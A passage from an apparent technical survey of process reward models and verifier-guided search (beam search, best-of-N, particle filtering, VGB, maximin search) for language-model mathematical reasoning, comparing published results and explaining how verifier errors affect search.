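Gan and colleagues did not match the compute used by beam search and best-of-N, but the amounts are roughly similar. Beam search generated 48 candidates per step, and the best-of-N figures are averages over five sample sizes from 8 to 128 solutions, with a mean of about 50. Beam search was ahead only with the new PRM, by 1.5 points. With the weakest verifier in the table, it did worse than a single unguided attempt, while best-of-N with the same verifier gained ten points. Beam search therefore depended much more on the verifier's quality than best-of-N did.

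### What the successful searches did differently

The match between verifier and generator made a large difference. Wang and colleagues trained their value model on completions written by the same 1.5-billion-parameter generator it later guided. When they replaced the value model with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen or Math-Shepherd PRM, search added only 0.4 points to a weighted vote. These PRMs were trained on shorter solutions by older models, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the generator's long reasoning differed too much from this training data.

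Their own value model also helped less with larger generators. Its lead over a plain majority vote fell from 5.9 points with a 7-billion-parameter generator to 1.4 points with a 14-billion-parameter one. With the larger generator, search beat the vote on three competitions but lost on AIME 2025, where it scored 59.6% and the vote scored 67.0%. The larger generators also had smaller budgets, so the verifier may not be the only cause of the smaller lead.

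The verifier also had fewer chances to discard a good solution in the successful searches. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an average solution filled about three blocks and so went through only about three selections. Yu and colleagues selected at every step, with up to 30 steps on MATH, and kept one candidate in eight instead of one in two. If each selection has a 10% chance of wrongly dropping a viable partial solution, any one such solution has a 73% chance of surviving three selections but only a 4% chance of surviving 30. Smaller blocks, which require more selections, lowered the accuracy of value-guided search on AIME 2024. Gambit also delays selection until solutions reach a minimum length, because early scores are too noisy.

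Wang and colleagues found that search helped when a weighted vote picked the final answer, but not when they returned the highest-scoring solution (best-of-N). One overrated solution is enough to make best-of-N return a wrong answer, whereas a wrong answer needs support from several solutions to win a vote. Gambit also ends with a weighted vote.

To test whether the intermediate scores helped, Wang and colleagues ran the same search but chose the surviving blocks at random, keeping the weighted vote at the end. Choosing by score was more accurate across the budgets they tested. This shows that a verifier can beat random selection over a whole search, at least when it makes only a few selections. Yu and colleagues did not test their repairs in a full search like this one.

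Problem difficulty probably also explains some of the disagreement. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the smallest generator solved 19.4% of the competition problems in a single attempt, which left plenty of room for guidance to help. Best-of-8 already scored above 93% on seven of the 23 sets that Cinquin and colleagues used, so no search could have gained much there.

There is less evidence for tasks without a checkable answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) prompted a language model to score unfinished responses from 0 to 100 against a set of grading criteria. Beam search using these scores improved as its budget grew and usually beat a single direct response, but it did worse with Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, particularly at small budgets. Even where it beat the direct response, it generated several times as much text. Best-of-N, which scored only complete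 responses, improved consistently as the number of responses grew.

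## Making the verifier more reliable

Beam search depends more on the verifier's quality than best-of-N does, so it should gain more from a better verifier. Researchers have cleaned up the training labels, changed what the score measures, had the verifier write out its checks, and adjusted its verdicts. Most measured the improvement on ProcessBench or by choosing among finished solutions. Few tested the verifier in a search that drops partial solutions, although a better benchmark score doesn't always produce a better search.

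### Keeping the labels that two methods agree on

Rollouts and language-model judges make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues at Qwen trained a PRM only on the solutions where the two methods agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the total. This PRM did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

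In this test, filtering undid the harm from the rollout labels but did little better than the judge's labels alone. It reduces the compute needed for training but not for labelling, because both methods must label every solution before the filter can discard any. Errors that both methods miss stay in the data. The discarded solutions probably include many with subtle errors, which are the most useful for training a verifier. The three PRMs hardly differed in best-of-8, and the comparison did not test them in search.

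### Step labels from a planner

Pisano and Navigli avoided both rollouts and judges by using planning problems, where software can compute the right label. They took eleven kinds of problem, including Blocksworld, Sokoban and sliding puzzles, and sampled good and bad moves from each state on the way to the goal. A planning program then searched for the shortest plan from the state that each move produced. The label depends on the result:

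- 0 for a move that the rules forbid
- 0.25 for a move into a dead end
- 0.5 for a move after which the best plan has to return to an earlier state
- 0.75 for any other legal move that is not part of a shortest plan
- 1 for a move that is part of a shortest plan

Templates turned the moves into English sentences, which gave almost a million labelled steps from 14,714 problems without using a language model. Unlike most human step labels, these cover viability and progress as well as correctness. However, dead ends are rare in the data because several of the domains remain solvable from almost any state.

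Pisano and Navigli then trained PRMs with and without the planning data. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of flawed ProcessBench solutions in which the PRM located the first error, then the percentage of correct solutions it accepted.

| Training | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Average F1, four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd data | 51.7 / 96.9 | 7.3 / 95.9 | 30.4 |
| Math-Shepherd and planning data | 58.0 / 93.8 | 19.2 / 81.1 | 44.0 |
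| PRM800K | 58.0 / 89.6 | 48.4 / 56.0 | 60.6 |
| PRM800K and planning data | 67.6 / 90.2 | 51.7 / 53.1 | 62.9 |
| Qwen team's 7B PRM | 72.0 / 96.4 | 55.7 / 85.5 | 73.5 |
| The same PRM, trained further on planning data | 73.4 / 95.9 | 57.9 / 81.1 | 73.6 |

The planning data reduced false positives in every case, but on OlympiadBench it also increased false negatives. Pisano and Navigli report an average relative improvement of 13.4% on ProcessBench, most of which comes from the weak Math-Shepherd model. The strongest PRM gained 0.1 points.

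The effect on planning problems was much larger. In a domain left out of training, the Qwen PRM located 9.5% of the errors before the extra training and 83.1% after it, while still accepting 98.9% of the correct solutions. The templates make this test easier than judging free text. Pisano and Navigli tested the PRMs only as error detectors. Planning problems would suit a search experiment well, because a planner could label every state that the search dropped.

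### Learning from final answers

Final answers take much less work to check than steps, but a wrong answer doesn't show which step caused it. Jia and colleagues try to locate the error by assuming that a solution is only as good as its worst step. After each step, their PRM estimates the probability that the solution so far contains an error. They train it by combining these estimates into one probability for the whole solution and comparing that with whether the final answer was wrong.

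The obvious way to combine them is to take the highest. When Jia and colleagues tried this, the PRM learned to judge only the last state, which contains all the earlier steps, and gave the others meaningless scores. They replaced the maximum with a weighted average, in which the weight of an estimate p is proportional to

exp(p ÷ temperature)

Suppose the estimates after four steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The plain average is about 0.48 and the maximum is 0.9. The weighted average is 0.61 at a temperature of 1 and 0.85 at a temperature of 0.2. The weighted average counts suspicious steps most but gives every step some weight, so training also improves the early scores.

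The temperature affects which errors the PRM makes. A high temperature spreads the blame for a wrong answer more evenly across the steps, so the trained PRM finds more errors but also gives low scores to correct steps that came before a mistake. As Jia and colleagues raised the temperature, F1 fell on GSM8K and rose on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions with only final answers as supervision averaged an F1 of 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for one trained on the same solutions with rollout labels. The rollouts therefore took a great deal of computation and produced a worse verifier. The PRM trained with final answers was still weak on hard problems, with an F1 of 19.9 on Omni-MATH.

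A solution can reach the correct final answer through flawed reasoning, so training labels based on final answers are sometimes wrong. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues instead derived the label for each whole solution from the human step labels in PRM800K. With these cleaner labels, their method nearly matched a process reward model (PRM) trained on every step label. In best-of-N on MATH problems, the PRM trained on final answers averaged 55.2%, compared with 54.2% for the best competing method and 50.2% for majority voting. They did not use this PRM to guide a search.

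Gan and colleagues, whose PRM did well in the beam searches described earlier, combined final answers with a smaller number of human step labels. Their PRM also allows for repairs. For each new step, it estimates a "break" probability, that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a "repair" probability, that the step fixes flawed reasoning. It then updates the score:

chance of being sound = previous chance × (1 − break) + (1 − previous chance) × repair

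If the chance that the state is sound is 0.9 and the next step has a break probability of 0.5 and a repair probability of 0, the score falls to 0.45. If the following step has a break probability of 0.1 and a repair probability of 0.8, the score recovers to about 0.85. A PRM that treats errors as permanent would keep the score low and might lead the search to drop a state that is sound again.

Gan and colleagues trained versions of this PRM with parts removed. The beam search column averages results on MATH and on Gaokao, a set of Chinese university-entrance problems.

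| Version | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 58.3 | 72.0% | 59.7% |
| Final answers only | 56.2 | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| Both, without repair | 64.5 | 73.6% | 68.9% |
| Both, with repair | 65.8 | 74.4% | 72.2% |

The PRM trained on step labels was slightly better at finding errors on ProcessBench than the one trained on final answers, but beam search solved ten percentage points fewer problems when it used the step-label PRM. Search needs an estimate of the chance of success, which step labels don't directly measure.

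With eight candidates per state, the full version beat the Qwen team's PRM in beam search by 4.6 points on MATH and 10.2 on Gaokao. Its newer base model probably accounts for part of the lead. When Gan and colleagues built the same kind of PRM on a smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model, it scored 3.5 points below the Qwen PRM on MATH and 2.9 points above it on Gaokao.

### Training without any labels

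Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without step labels or final answers. They gave a 14-billion-parameter language model several solutions in a row, with each step marked as correct or incorrect up to a proposed first error. The probabilities the model assigned to those marks indicated how plausible the proposed errors were. They trained the PRM to propose errors that made the whole batch of marks plausible.

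Reading several solutions together helped. The same language model had an F1 of 49.8 on GSM8K and 26.6 on Omni-MATH when it judged each solution separately, while the trained PRM scored 58.3 and 39.8. The best PRMs still had higher F1, but the difference hardly showed in best-of-8. Ten PRMs, including this one and the Qwen team's, all averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%, even though at least one of the eight solutions was correct for 69.1% of the problems.

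Gadetsky and colleagues also used the PRM in diverse verifier tree search, with up to 256 solutions per problem. For a generator with one billion parameters, this search beat majority voting by 6.9 points and best-of-N by 2.8. With larger generators, it lowered accuracy. The PRM may have been good enough to guide a weak generator but not a strong one, which would fit the earlier finding that strong generators' errors are harder to detect.

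### Scoring progress

A verifier that scores correctness gives full marks to a step that merely restates the problem. A value model has a related weakness, because a restatement inherits the value of the state before it. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) instead scores each step by the change it makes to the chance of success:

progress = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

Suppose a beam search has two candidate steps. One restates what the solution has already established and leaves the chance of success at 0.6, so its progress is 0. The other raises the chance from 0.3 to 0.5, so its progress is 0.2. A value model ranks the restatement first, and may do so again if the next step is another restatement, while a progress score ranks it second. Scoring progress addresses the stalling that human annotators saw in PRM800K and the redundant steps that most PRMs failed to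 recognise in PRMBench.

Subtracting the chance of success from the starting state affects the ranking only when candidates continue different states. Candidates that continue the same state have the same starting chance, so subtracting it doesn't change their order. A search that keeps only one state would therefore choose the same step with or without the subtraction, if both scores used the same estimates.

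A score based only on progress can also be misleading. A solution with a 95% chance of success can gain at most five more percentage points, so the score may favour a poor state that has just improved. Adding the chance of success to the score, as in the combined reward described earlier, reduces this problem. Scoring progress can also cause false negatives, because a step that only introduces notation may leave the chance of success unchanged and get a progress score of zero, even if a later step depends on it.

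*Rewarding Progress* measures the chance of success with a separate model, the "prover", rather than with the generator that the search uses. A useful prover has to succeed more often after good steps than after bad ones, so a model that succeeds from every state, or fails from every state, would measure no progress. Rollouts from the prover would be too slow during a search, so a "process advantage verifier" learns to predict the progress.

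Unlike many of the other methods, this one has been tested directly in search. Search guided by process advantage verifiers was more than 8% more accurate than search guided by outcome reward models, and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient. But outcome reward models don't score steps, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from scoring steps at all and how much comes from scoring their progress instead of using an ordinary value estimate.

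### Writing out the check

Generative verifiers trained to judge steps include ThinkPRM, GenPRM, R-PRM and the newer GPRM. When judging a step, GPRM reads the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues, who developed GPRM, report that its F1 on ProcessBench fell from 72.3 to 61.1 when they left out the earlier verdicts.

The next table compares three generative verifiers with three PRMs that give a score directly. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated eight candidates for each step, and the search kept only the one with the highest score. The last two columns show average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems. For comparison, a single attempt solved 41.0% and a majority vote over eight attempts solved 48.0%. Most of the figures come from GPRM's developers, but the ProcessBench results for the Qwen team's PRM come from Pisano and Navigli.

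| Verifier | OlympiadBench, errors located / correct solutions accepted | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | 15.0 / 71.1 | 31.5 | – | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 35.7 / 87.3 | 56.5 | 47.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen team's PRM, 7B | 55.7 / 85.5 | 73.5 | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| R-PRM, 7B, generative | 60.2 / 67.8 | 70.4 | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| GenPRM, 7B, generative | 68.2 / 75.8 | 74.3 | – | – |
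| GPRM, 4B, generative | 68.0 / 75.3 | 74.3 | 50.1% | 55.0% |

The average F1 scores of GenPRM and the Qwen team's PRM are less than a point apart, but on OlympiadBench GenPRM located more of the errors and accepted fewer of the correct solutions. R-PRM and GPRM differ from the Qwen PRM in the same way. Written checking seems to reduce false positives on hard problems but increase false negatives, although differences in training data could also contribute.

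In the search test, only the two generative verifiers beat the majority vote. Across the test's nine verifiers of up to 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ProcessBench F1 and search accuracy is about 0.85. ProcessBench can therefore separate good verifiers from poor ones, even if it is unreliable for choosing between two with similar scores.

GPRM's average in search was 5.6 points higher than R-PRM's, but 2.5 of those points came from AMC 2023, a set of only 40 competition problems. GPRM solved 85% of them and R-PRM 70%. GPRM also had the advantage of reading completed candidates.

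Zhang and colleagues measured how those completions affected accuracy and token use in an earlier version of the same verifier. Without completions, search reached 48.6% accuracy and used about 152,000 tokens per problem, counting both input and output. With them, it reached 55.0% and used about 262,000 tokens. In best-of-8, where the solutions are already complete, letting the verifier read the later steps raised accuracy from 47.8% to 50.0% and token use by only 16%. Search with completions was therefore five points more accurate than best-of-8 but used 1.6 times as many tokens, so a fair comparison would have given best-of-N more solutions.

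### Voting over repeated verdicts

A generative verifier can check the same solution several times and take the most common verdict. Zhou and colleagues compared this voting with their own method, VerifySteer, which changes the verifier's internal activations. Each vote used four verdicts on ProcessBench and eight on Hard2Verify. The pairs in the next table again give the percentage of flawed solutions in which the verifier located the first error, then the percentage of correct solutions it accepted. The ProcessBench figures are averages over its four collections.

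| Verifier and benchmark | One verdict | Vote | VerifySteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, ProcessBench | 16.0 / 60.5 | 16.2 / 67.8 | 19.1 / 68.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 60.6 / 83.2 | 64.3 / 82.8 | 63.7 / 83.7 |
| Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning, Hard2Verify | 18.0 / 78.6 | 18.8 / 92.1 | 21.5 / 76.2 |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | 28.5 / 76.2 | 28.3 / 87.3 | 37.3 / 81.0 |

Voting made the 8-billion-parameter model better at finding errors on ProcessBench, where it already found most of them. In the other three rows, the verifier missed most errors, and voting didn't help it find more but only made it reject fewer correct solutions. Voting selects the verdict that the verifier gives most often, so it can't catch an error that the verifier usually misses.

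Taking the most common verdict may make this worse. Suppose three of eight verdicts are "no error", two place the error at step 4, two at step 5 and one at step 7. The most common verdict is "no error", although five of the eight place an error somewhere. A search could instead count those five together as rejections.

A stricter rule accepts a step only if every check accepts it. With k independent checks, the false-positive rate falls from FPR to FPR^k, while the false-negative rate rises from FNR to 1 − (1 − FNR)^k. If a single check has a false-positive rate of 50% and a false-negative rate of 5%, four checks give rates of about 6% and 19%. Checks by the same model share many mistakes, so both changes will be smaller in practice.

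Voting also takes much more computation. On Hard2Verify, eight verdicts from the Qwen model took about 545 trillion arithmetic operations per solution, compared with 70 trillion for one verdict. A search would have to repeat this computation for every candidate it scores. Zhou and colleagues tested the votes on error detection and did not use them to guide a search.

### Adjusting the verifier's strictness

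A generative verifier typically writes one paragraph about each step, with a blank line between paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues found that the verifier's internal activations at that blank line already indicate whether it will accept or reject the next step.

To find the relevant pattern, they had the verifier check each of 500 flawed solutions 16 times and kept those where at least one check found the first error and at least one missed it. They then averaged the activations just before correct rejections and subtracted the average just before false acceptances. The difference, d, is a direction that makes the verifier stricter. They used correct solutions in the same way to find a direction that makes it more lenient.

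During a check, VerifySteer adds a multiple of the direction to the activations h and restores their original length:

new h = |h| × (h + a × d) ÷ |h + a × d|

Here a sets the strength. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, the strict direction removed up to a third of the cases where the verifier accepted a flawed solution, and the lenient direction removed up to 57% of the cases where it rejected a correct one. In the earlier bandages example, the stricter verifier redid the arithmetic and found x + 59.

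Applying the same direction to every solution reduces one type of error but increases the other, much as moving the threshold on a numerical score does. VerifySteer avoids part of this trade-off by choosing a direction for each solution. A small network uses the model's activations for the problem and solution to estimate whether the solution is correct. VerifySteer then makes the verifier stricter if the solution seems flawed, makes it more lenient if the solution seems correct, and changes nothing if the estimate is uncertain. It also skips any blank line where the activations already point in the chosen direction.

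A made-up example shows why this can reduce both errors. Suppose a verifier accepts 40% of flawed solutions and rejects 20% of correct ones. The strict setting changes these rates to 25% and 35%, and the lenient setting to 55% and 10%. If the small network picks the appropriate setting 80% of the time, the verifier accepts 31% of flawed solutions (0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 55) and rejects 15% of correct ones (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 35). If the network is right only half the time, the rates are 40% and 22.5%, which is no better than without steering.

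In the table above, VerifySteer improved both figures in three of the four rows. The exception was the Qwen model on Hard2Verify, which located more errors but accepted slightly fewer correct solutions. The clearest gain was for FARE-20B, whose F1 rose from 41.5 to 51.1. A vote of eight reached 42.7. Steering needed about 10 trillion operations per solution, while the vote needed 62 trillion.

Zhou and colleagues did not test VerifySteer in a search, and its routing may not transfer easily to one. The small network judges finished solutions, where later steps and the final answer can reveal that something went wrong. A partial solution has fewer clues, so the network would probably choose the wrong setting more often.

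### Learning how far to trust a score

The methods above try to make scores more accurate. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a PRM to estimate how reliable each of its scores is. Ordinary training on rollouts treats 8 successes in 16 attempts as an exact 50% chance of success, although another 16 attempts might give 6 or 11. Their model, BetaPRM, predicts a range of plausible success chances and is trained to assign high probability to the observed number of successes.

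BetaPRM describes this range with a mean μ, which is the usual score, and a concentration κ, which is higher when the model is more certain. The standard deviation is

σ = √(μ × (1 − μ) ÷ (κ + 1))

and the adjusted score is

μ − λσ

where λ sets how heavily to penalise uncertainty. The penalty should reduce false positives, because a high score that the model itself considers doubtful no longer ranks so high. This matters most when a search compares many candidates, since the highest score is then often a flattering error.

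Penalizing uncertainty can also create false negatives. Suppose an unusual but viable state has a mean of 0.6 and a concentration of 3, while a familiar-looking dead end has a mean of 0.45 and a concentration of 99. Their standard deviations are about 0.24 and 0.05. With λ = 1, the adjusted scores are about 0.36 and 0.40, so the dead end ranks first, as it does for any λ above about 0.77. A search that prunes by adjusted score will therefore tend to drop unfamiliar approaches, which may be the only ones that solve a hard problem.

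Li and colleagues tested BetaPRM on mathematics problems with images. It detected wrong steps about as well as a standard PRM trained on the same data, with F1 differences of at most 1.2 points across four base models. In best-of-16 it was more accurate by 1.3 to 3.4 points on average. Those gains came from a related rule that subtracts a fixed penalty for each highly uncertain step, not from the adjusted score above.

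They used the adjusted score in a method that decides how many solutions to generate. It stops when the best solution's score minus an allowance for uncertainty exceeds every rival's score plus the same kind of allowance. Otherwise, it takes the rival with the highest score plus allowance, cuts it off at a weak or uncertain step, and has the generator continue from there. Uncertainty counts against a solution when the method ranks answers but in its favour when the method chooses which one to continue, which gives an unfamiliar approach another chance.

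With one generator, this method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-16 and was 1.1 to 1.3 points more accurate on each of four problem sets. The gains are small, and on OlympiadBench the reported percentages correspond to two more problems out of 150. Without its early-stopping rule, the method was no more accurate than ordinary best-of-16 on any of the four sets. Li and colleagues suggest that the additional solutions gave an imperfect PRM more chances to select a wrong one.

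The training data limits the learned reliability. BetaPRM learns to assign high uncertainty where its predictions disagree with the rollouts. If the completer regularly repairs a certain kind of mistake, the rollouts will consistently support a high score, and the PRM can give a flawed step a high score with high confidence. Li and colleagues did not test the adjusted score in beam or tree search, where pruning would make its false negatives most harmful.

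## Making the search tolerate a faulty verifier

A search can also keep the same verifier but let each score affect the outcome less. It can undo steps, keep some low-scoring states, avoid filling the beam with near copies of one state, or wait for finished solutions before judging the early steps. Yu and colleagues tried simple versions of this when they chose which candidates to keep partly at random or scored a single rollout per candidate. The methods below go further, and most have results from complete searches.

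### Erasing steps as well as adding them

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* uses a toy generator to show how small errors build up. The generator writes strings of H letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, and a string is correct if it contains no c. The aim is to produce correct strings in the same proportions as the generator would, so all of them should be equally likely.

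The standard method chooses each letter with a probability proportional to the generator's probability for the letter times the verifier's score for the resulting string. With exact scores, a and b each have a probability of one half. If the verifier overrates every string ending in a by 10%, the probability of a rises to 1.1 ÷ 2.1, or 52.4%. A string of 100 letters then contains about 52 a's on average instead of 50, which is hard to notice because the standard deviation is 5. A string of 10,000 letters contains about 5,238 instead of 5,000, with a standard deviation of only 50, so nearly every string has more a's than exact scores would normally produce. The distortion grows with the size of the error times the square root of the string's length.

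Every string the method produces in this example is still correct, because any string containing a c scores zero. The error affects which correct strings it produces, so it matters for tasks that need variety but not for a search that needs one right answer.

In a second example, which is closer to the problem in search, the generator writes a string of 0s and 1s, and a string with more 1s is better. The verifier's scores lag one step behind, so both candidates for the next digit get the same score and the method chooses between them at random. The next score shows whether the choice was good, but the method can't go back and change it.

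The paper's own method, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), can go back. It walks at random through the tree of partial solutions. On half of its moves it stays where it is, which the proof requires. Otherwise it either erases the latest step or adds a new one, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

- erasing the latest step: the score of the current state
- adding a step: the generator's probability for that step × the score of the state it leads to

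In the three-letter example, when the walk is partway through a string that ends in b, it erases the b 49% of the time, adds an a 27% of the time and adds a b 24% of the time. If the string ends in a, the walk erases the a 51% of the time. The walk adds a, the overrated letter, too often, but it also erases a more often than b.

In the long run these two effects cancel exactly, because a state's score controls both how often the walk enters the state from its parent and how often it goes back. The share of time the walk spends at a finished solution is proportional to the generator's probability for that solution times its final score, whatever the intermediate scores are. If a program can check final answers exactly, the finished solutions appear in the right proportions, and errors in the intermediate scores only affect how long the walk takes to reach those proportions.

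It can take very long. The main theorem assumes exact final scores and intermediate scores within a factor of 1 + ε of the true chance of success, in either direction. The number of moves then grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

H² × (1 + ε)⁴

A walk may also stop at an unfinished solution, and repeating it until it stops at a finished one raises the total number of moves to about H³, where H is the number of steps in a solution. Making the walk stay longer at finished solutions brings the total back to H². For a 30-step solution, H² is 900 moves, thirty times as many as writing the solution straight through.

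The size of the errors matters even more than the length. If every score is within a factor of 2, the second term is 16. If the verifier gives 0.7 to a state with a 0.1% chance of success, the factor is 700 and the term is about 240 billion. A dead end has no chance of success, so any positive score for it violates the assumption. The theorem covers a verifier that is moderately wrong everywhere, but not one that produces gross false positives, as GPT-4o did in Sudoku. VGB can still back out of an overrated dead end, but the theorem gives no useful limit on how long that takes.

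Another theorem does not assume exact final scores and requires only that the errors be moderate on average over the states that correct solutions pass through. Its guarantee is also weaker: VGB will give most correct solutions a probability not too far below the right one, and the number of moves grows as H⁵.

Most of the experiments measured variety and proportions as well as correctness. In one, a small transformer completed strings of nested brackets (the "Dyck grammar"). Its training data contained few round brackets, so it often failed on openings made only of round brackets. The researchers compared VGB with two methods that choose among up to 32 candidate blocks of text and make about as many calls to the generator as VGB does. No setting of either method beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct completions.

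In another experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that appends an item to a list. VGB matched the intended distribution of test-case lengths better than the standard method, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. The two methods did about equally well on the types of object in the test cases and on the share of distinct test cases (37.4% and 37.0%). All of the test cases were valid, so the experiment did not test whether VGB finds correct answers more often.

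A synthetic task gives better evidence for search. The verifier had trouble learning to score many positions, but other positions showed whether the earlier choices had been good, as in the example with delayed scores. VGB found a correct answer in less time than the standard method, and its advantage grew as answers got longer. On most of the other tasks, its benefits required extra computation. None of the experiments used a PRM on written mathematics.

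### Resampling in proportion to scores

Beam search drops every state below its cut-off, however small the difference in score. Particle filtering, a method from statistics, replaces the cut-off with weighted random sampling. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language models guided by a PRM. The search keeps N partial solutions, or "particles". The generator extends each by one step, the PRM scores the results, and the search draws N of them at random, with replacement, to form the next generation. As in the random selection that Yu and colleagues tried, the chance of drawing a particle is proportional to exp(w), where the weight w comes from the PRM's scores.

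Suppose four particles have weights of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Under a softmax, their chances of being drawn are 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. After four draws, the next generation contains on average 2.1 copies of the first particle and 0.3 copies of the last. The last particle survives 26% of the time, whereas a beam search that keeps the best two would always drop it. With 32 particles in the same proportions, at least one of the eight lowest-scoring particles survives 91% of the time. Protection against false negatives therefore depends on having many particles, or several that follow the same underrated approach.

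Puri and colleagues show a real case in which the PRM scored the first step of a correct solution below the first step of a wrong one. The table gives their main results with a budget of 32 solutions and the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM. Each cell shows the percentage of MATH problems solved, then the number of AIME 2024 problems solved out of 30.

| Generator | Best-of-N | Beam search | Diverse verifier tree search | Particle filtering |
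|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67.8 / 1 | 76.2 / 5 | 76.6 / 4 | 79.3 / 6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 81.8 / 4 | 83.0 / 4 | 82.8 / 5 | 84.6 / 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.6 / 5 | 86.9 / 7 | 84.6 / 6 | 87.7 / 10 |

Particle filtering did best in every row, but its lead over beam search on MATH shrank from 3.1 points with the weakest generator to 0.8 points (four problems out of 500) with the strongest. Puri and colleagues report that particle filtering scales 4 to 16 times faster than the next best method. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, diverse verifier tree search needed a budget of 128 to match particle filtering with a budget of 8. If the system caches the generator's computation for shared prefixes, particle filtering takes about as long as generating N independent solutions, though the PRM also has to score every step.

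A method can raise average accuracy while lowering it on some problems. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, checked for this by running particle filtering and best-of-N 100 times on each of 500 MATH problems, with N = 32. Particle filtering was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of problems.

They also proved a limit on how far its output can stray from the right proportions. If H is the number of steps and N the number of particles, then

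error ≤ H × √(C × (D + 1) ÷ N)

C is the largest factor by which restricting the generator to correct solutions can raise the probability of a single step. D measures how far the verifier's scores distort the proportions of partial solutions. With H = 30, C = 2 and D = 1, guaranteeing an error below 10% takes 360,000 particles. The formula gives only an upper limit on the number needed, and particle filtering clearly helps with far fewer. All the particles also advance at the same time, so the waiting time grows with H, whereas VGB has to make at least about H² moves one after another.

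The theory did not predict accuracy on mathematics. Golowich and colleagues made a PRM's scores more or less extreme on ten MATH problems, and the settings with a larger measured error often gave more correct answers. They suspect that extreme scores remove wrong partial solutions more thoroughly but also remove some correct ones. A search that needs only one correct answer can tolerate that loss, so theorems about proportions, including those for VGB, apply a different standard from the one that matters for most searches.

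### When the lottery is too one-sided

If one weight is much larger than the rest, nearly every draw picks the same particle and the search becomes almost greedy. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, found that PRMs cause this early in a solution. The Qwen PRM's scores for the first 1,000 tokens of solutions were consistently higher than estimates of the true chance of success. The drawing probabilities also had high variance early on.

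They measure diversity with the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared drawing probabilities. For the weights 2, 1, 1 and 0 it is 2.7 out of a possible 4. For 5, 1, 1 and 0 it is only 1.1, because the first particle has a 96% chance of being drawn each time. When the effective sample size falls to half of N or less during the first half of the search, their method, entropic particle filtering, divides the weights by

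temperature = (N ÷ effective sample size) × (1 − t ÷ T)

where t is the current step and T the maximum number of steps. A tenth of the way through, the second set of weights gives a temperature of 3.3. The first particle's chance then falls from 96% to 55%, and the last one's rises from 0.6% to 12%. An optional extra has the generator write one more step for each particle, multiplies the particle's chance by the score of that step, and then discards the step.

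On random sets of 128 problems, the method without this extra raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH from 60.2% to 66.4%, a gain of eight problems. It solved two or three more problems on each of two harder sets. With a 7-billion-parameter generator, the gains were at most two problems per set. Plain particle filtering scored 60.2% on MATH in this test and beam search scored 62.5%, although Puri and colleagues had found the opposite order with the same generator and PRM. Particle filtering's advantage over beam search is therefore less certain than its advantage over best-of-N.

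### Keeping states that differ from each other

Choosing at random among the leading states doesn't help much if they all contain the same mistake. Joo and Klabjan, whose theorems explain why the top score is often an overestimate, propose a way to choose a varied beam. Their method assumes that a verifier makes similar errors on similar states. For example, if it overrates one solution that confuses two triangles, it will probably overrate others that do.

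To choose m states, the method looks for the set with the highest value of

(sum of the scores) − B × √(sum of the similarities over all pairs)

The second sum counts each pair in both orders and includes each state's similarity to itself, which is 1. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1 and depends on the angle between the PRM's internal representations of the two states. B sets how large the verifier's errors might be. If errors vary smoothly between similar states, the subtracted penalty is the largest total error the set could contain. The method therefore picks the set with the best worst case, which is why Joo and Klabjan call it maximin search. The penalty is 16B for sixteen identical states and 4B for sixteen unrelated ones.

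Suppose a search can keep two of three states. Two of the three, scoring 0.90 and 0.88, are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.95. The third scores 0.70 and has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. With B = 0.5, the two similar states together have a value of 1.78 − 0.5 × √3.9 = 0.79. The states scoring 0.90 and 0.70 together have a value of 1.60 − 0.5 × √2.2 = 0.86, so the search keeps those, while ordinary beam search would keep the two similar states.

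Joo and Klabjan tested the method in 16 settings, combining two small generators, four problem sets and budgets of 16 and 64 solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM scored the steps. The table shows percentage accuracy with a budget of 16, then 64. The AIME figures are averages over three runs on 30 problems.

| Generator and problems | Best-of-N | PRM beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
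| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 87.3 / 88.4 | 87.4 / 87.5 | 88.9 / 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 75.2 / 76.8 | 72.4 / 76.6 | 76.8 / 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 / 16.7 | 8.9 / 15.6 | 16.7 / 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 15.6 / 17.8 | 13.3 / 17.8 | 15.6 / 17.8 |
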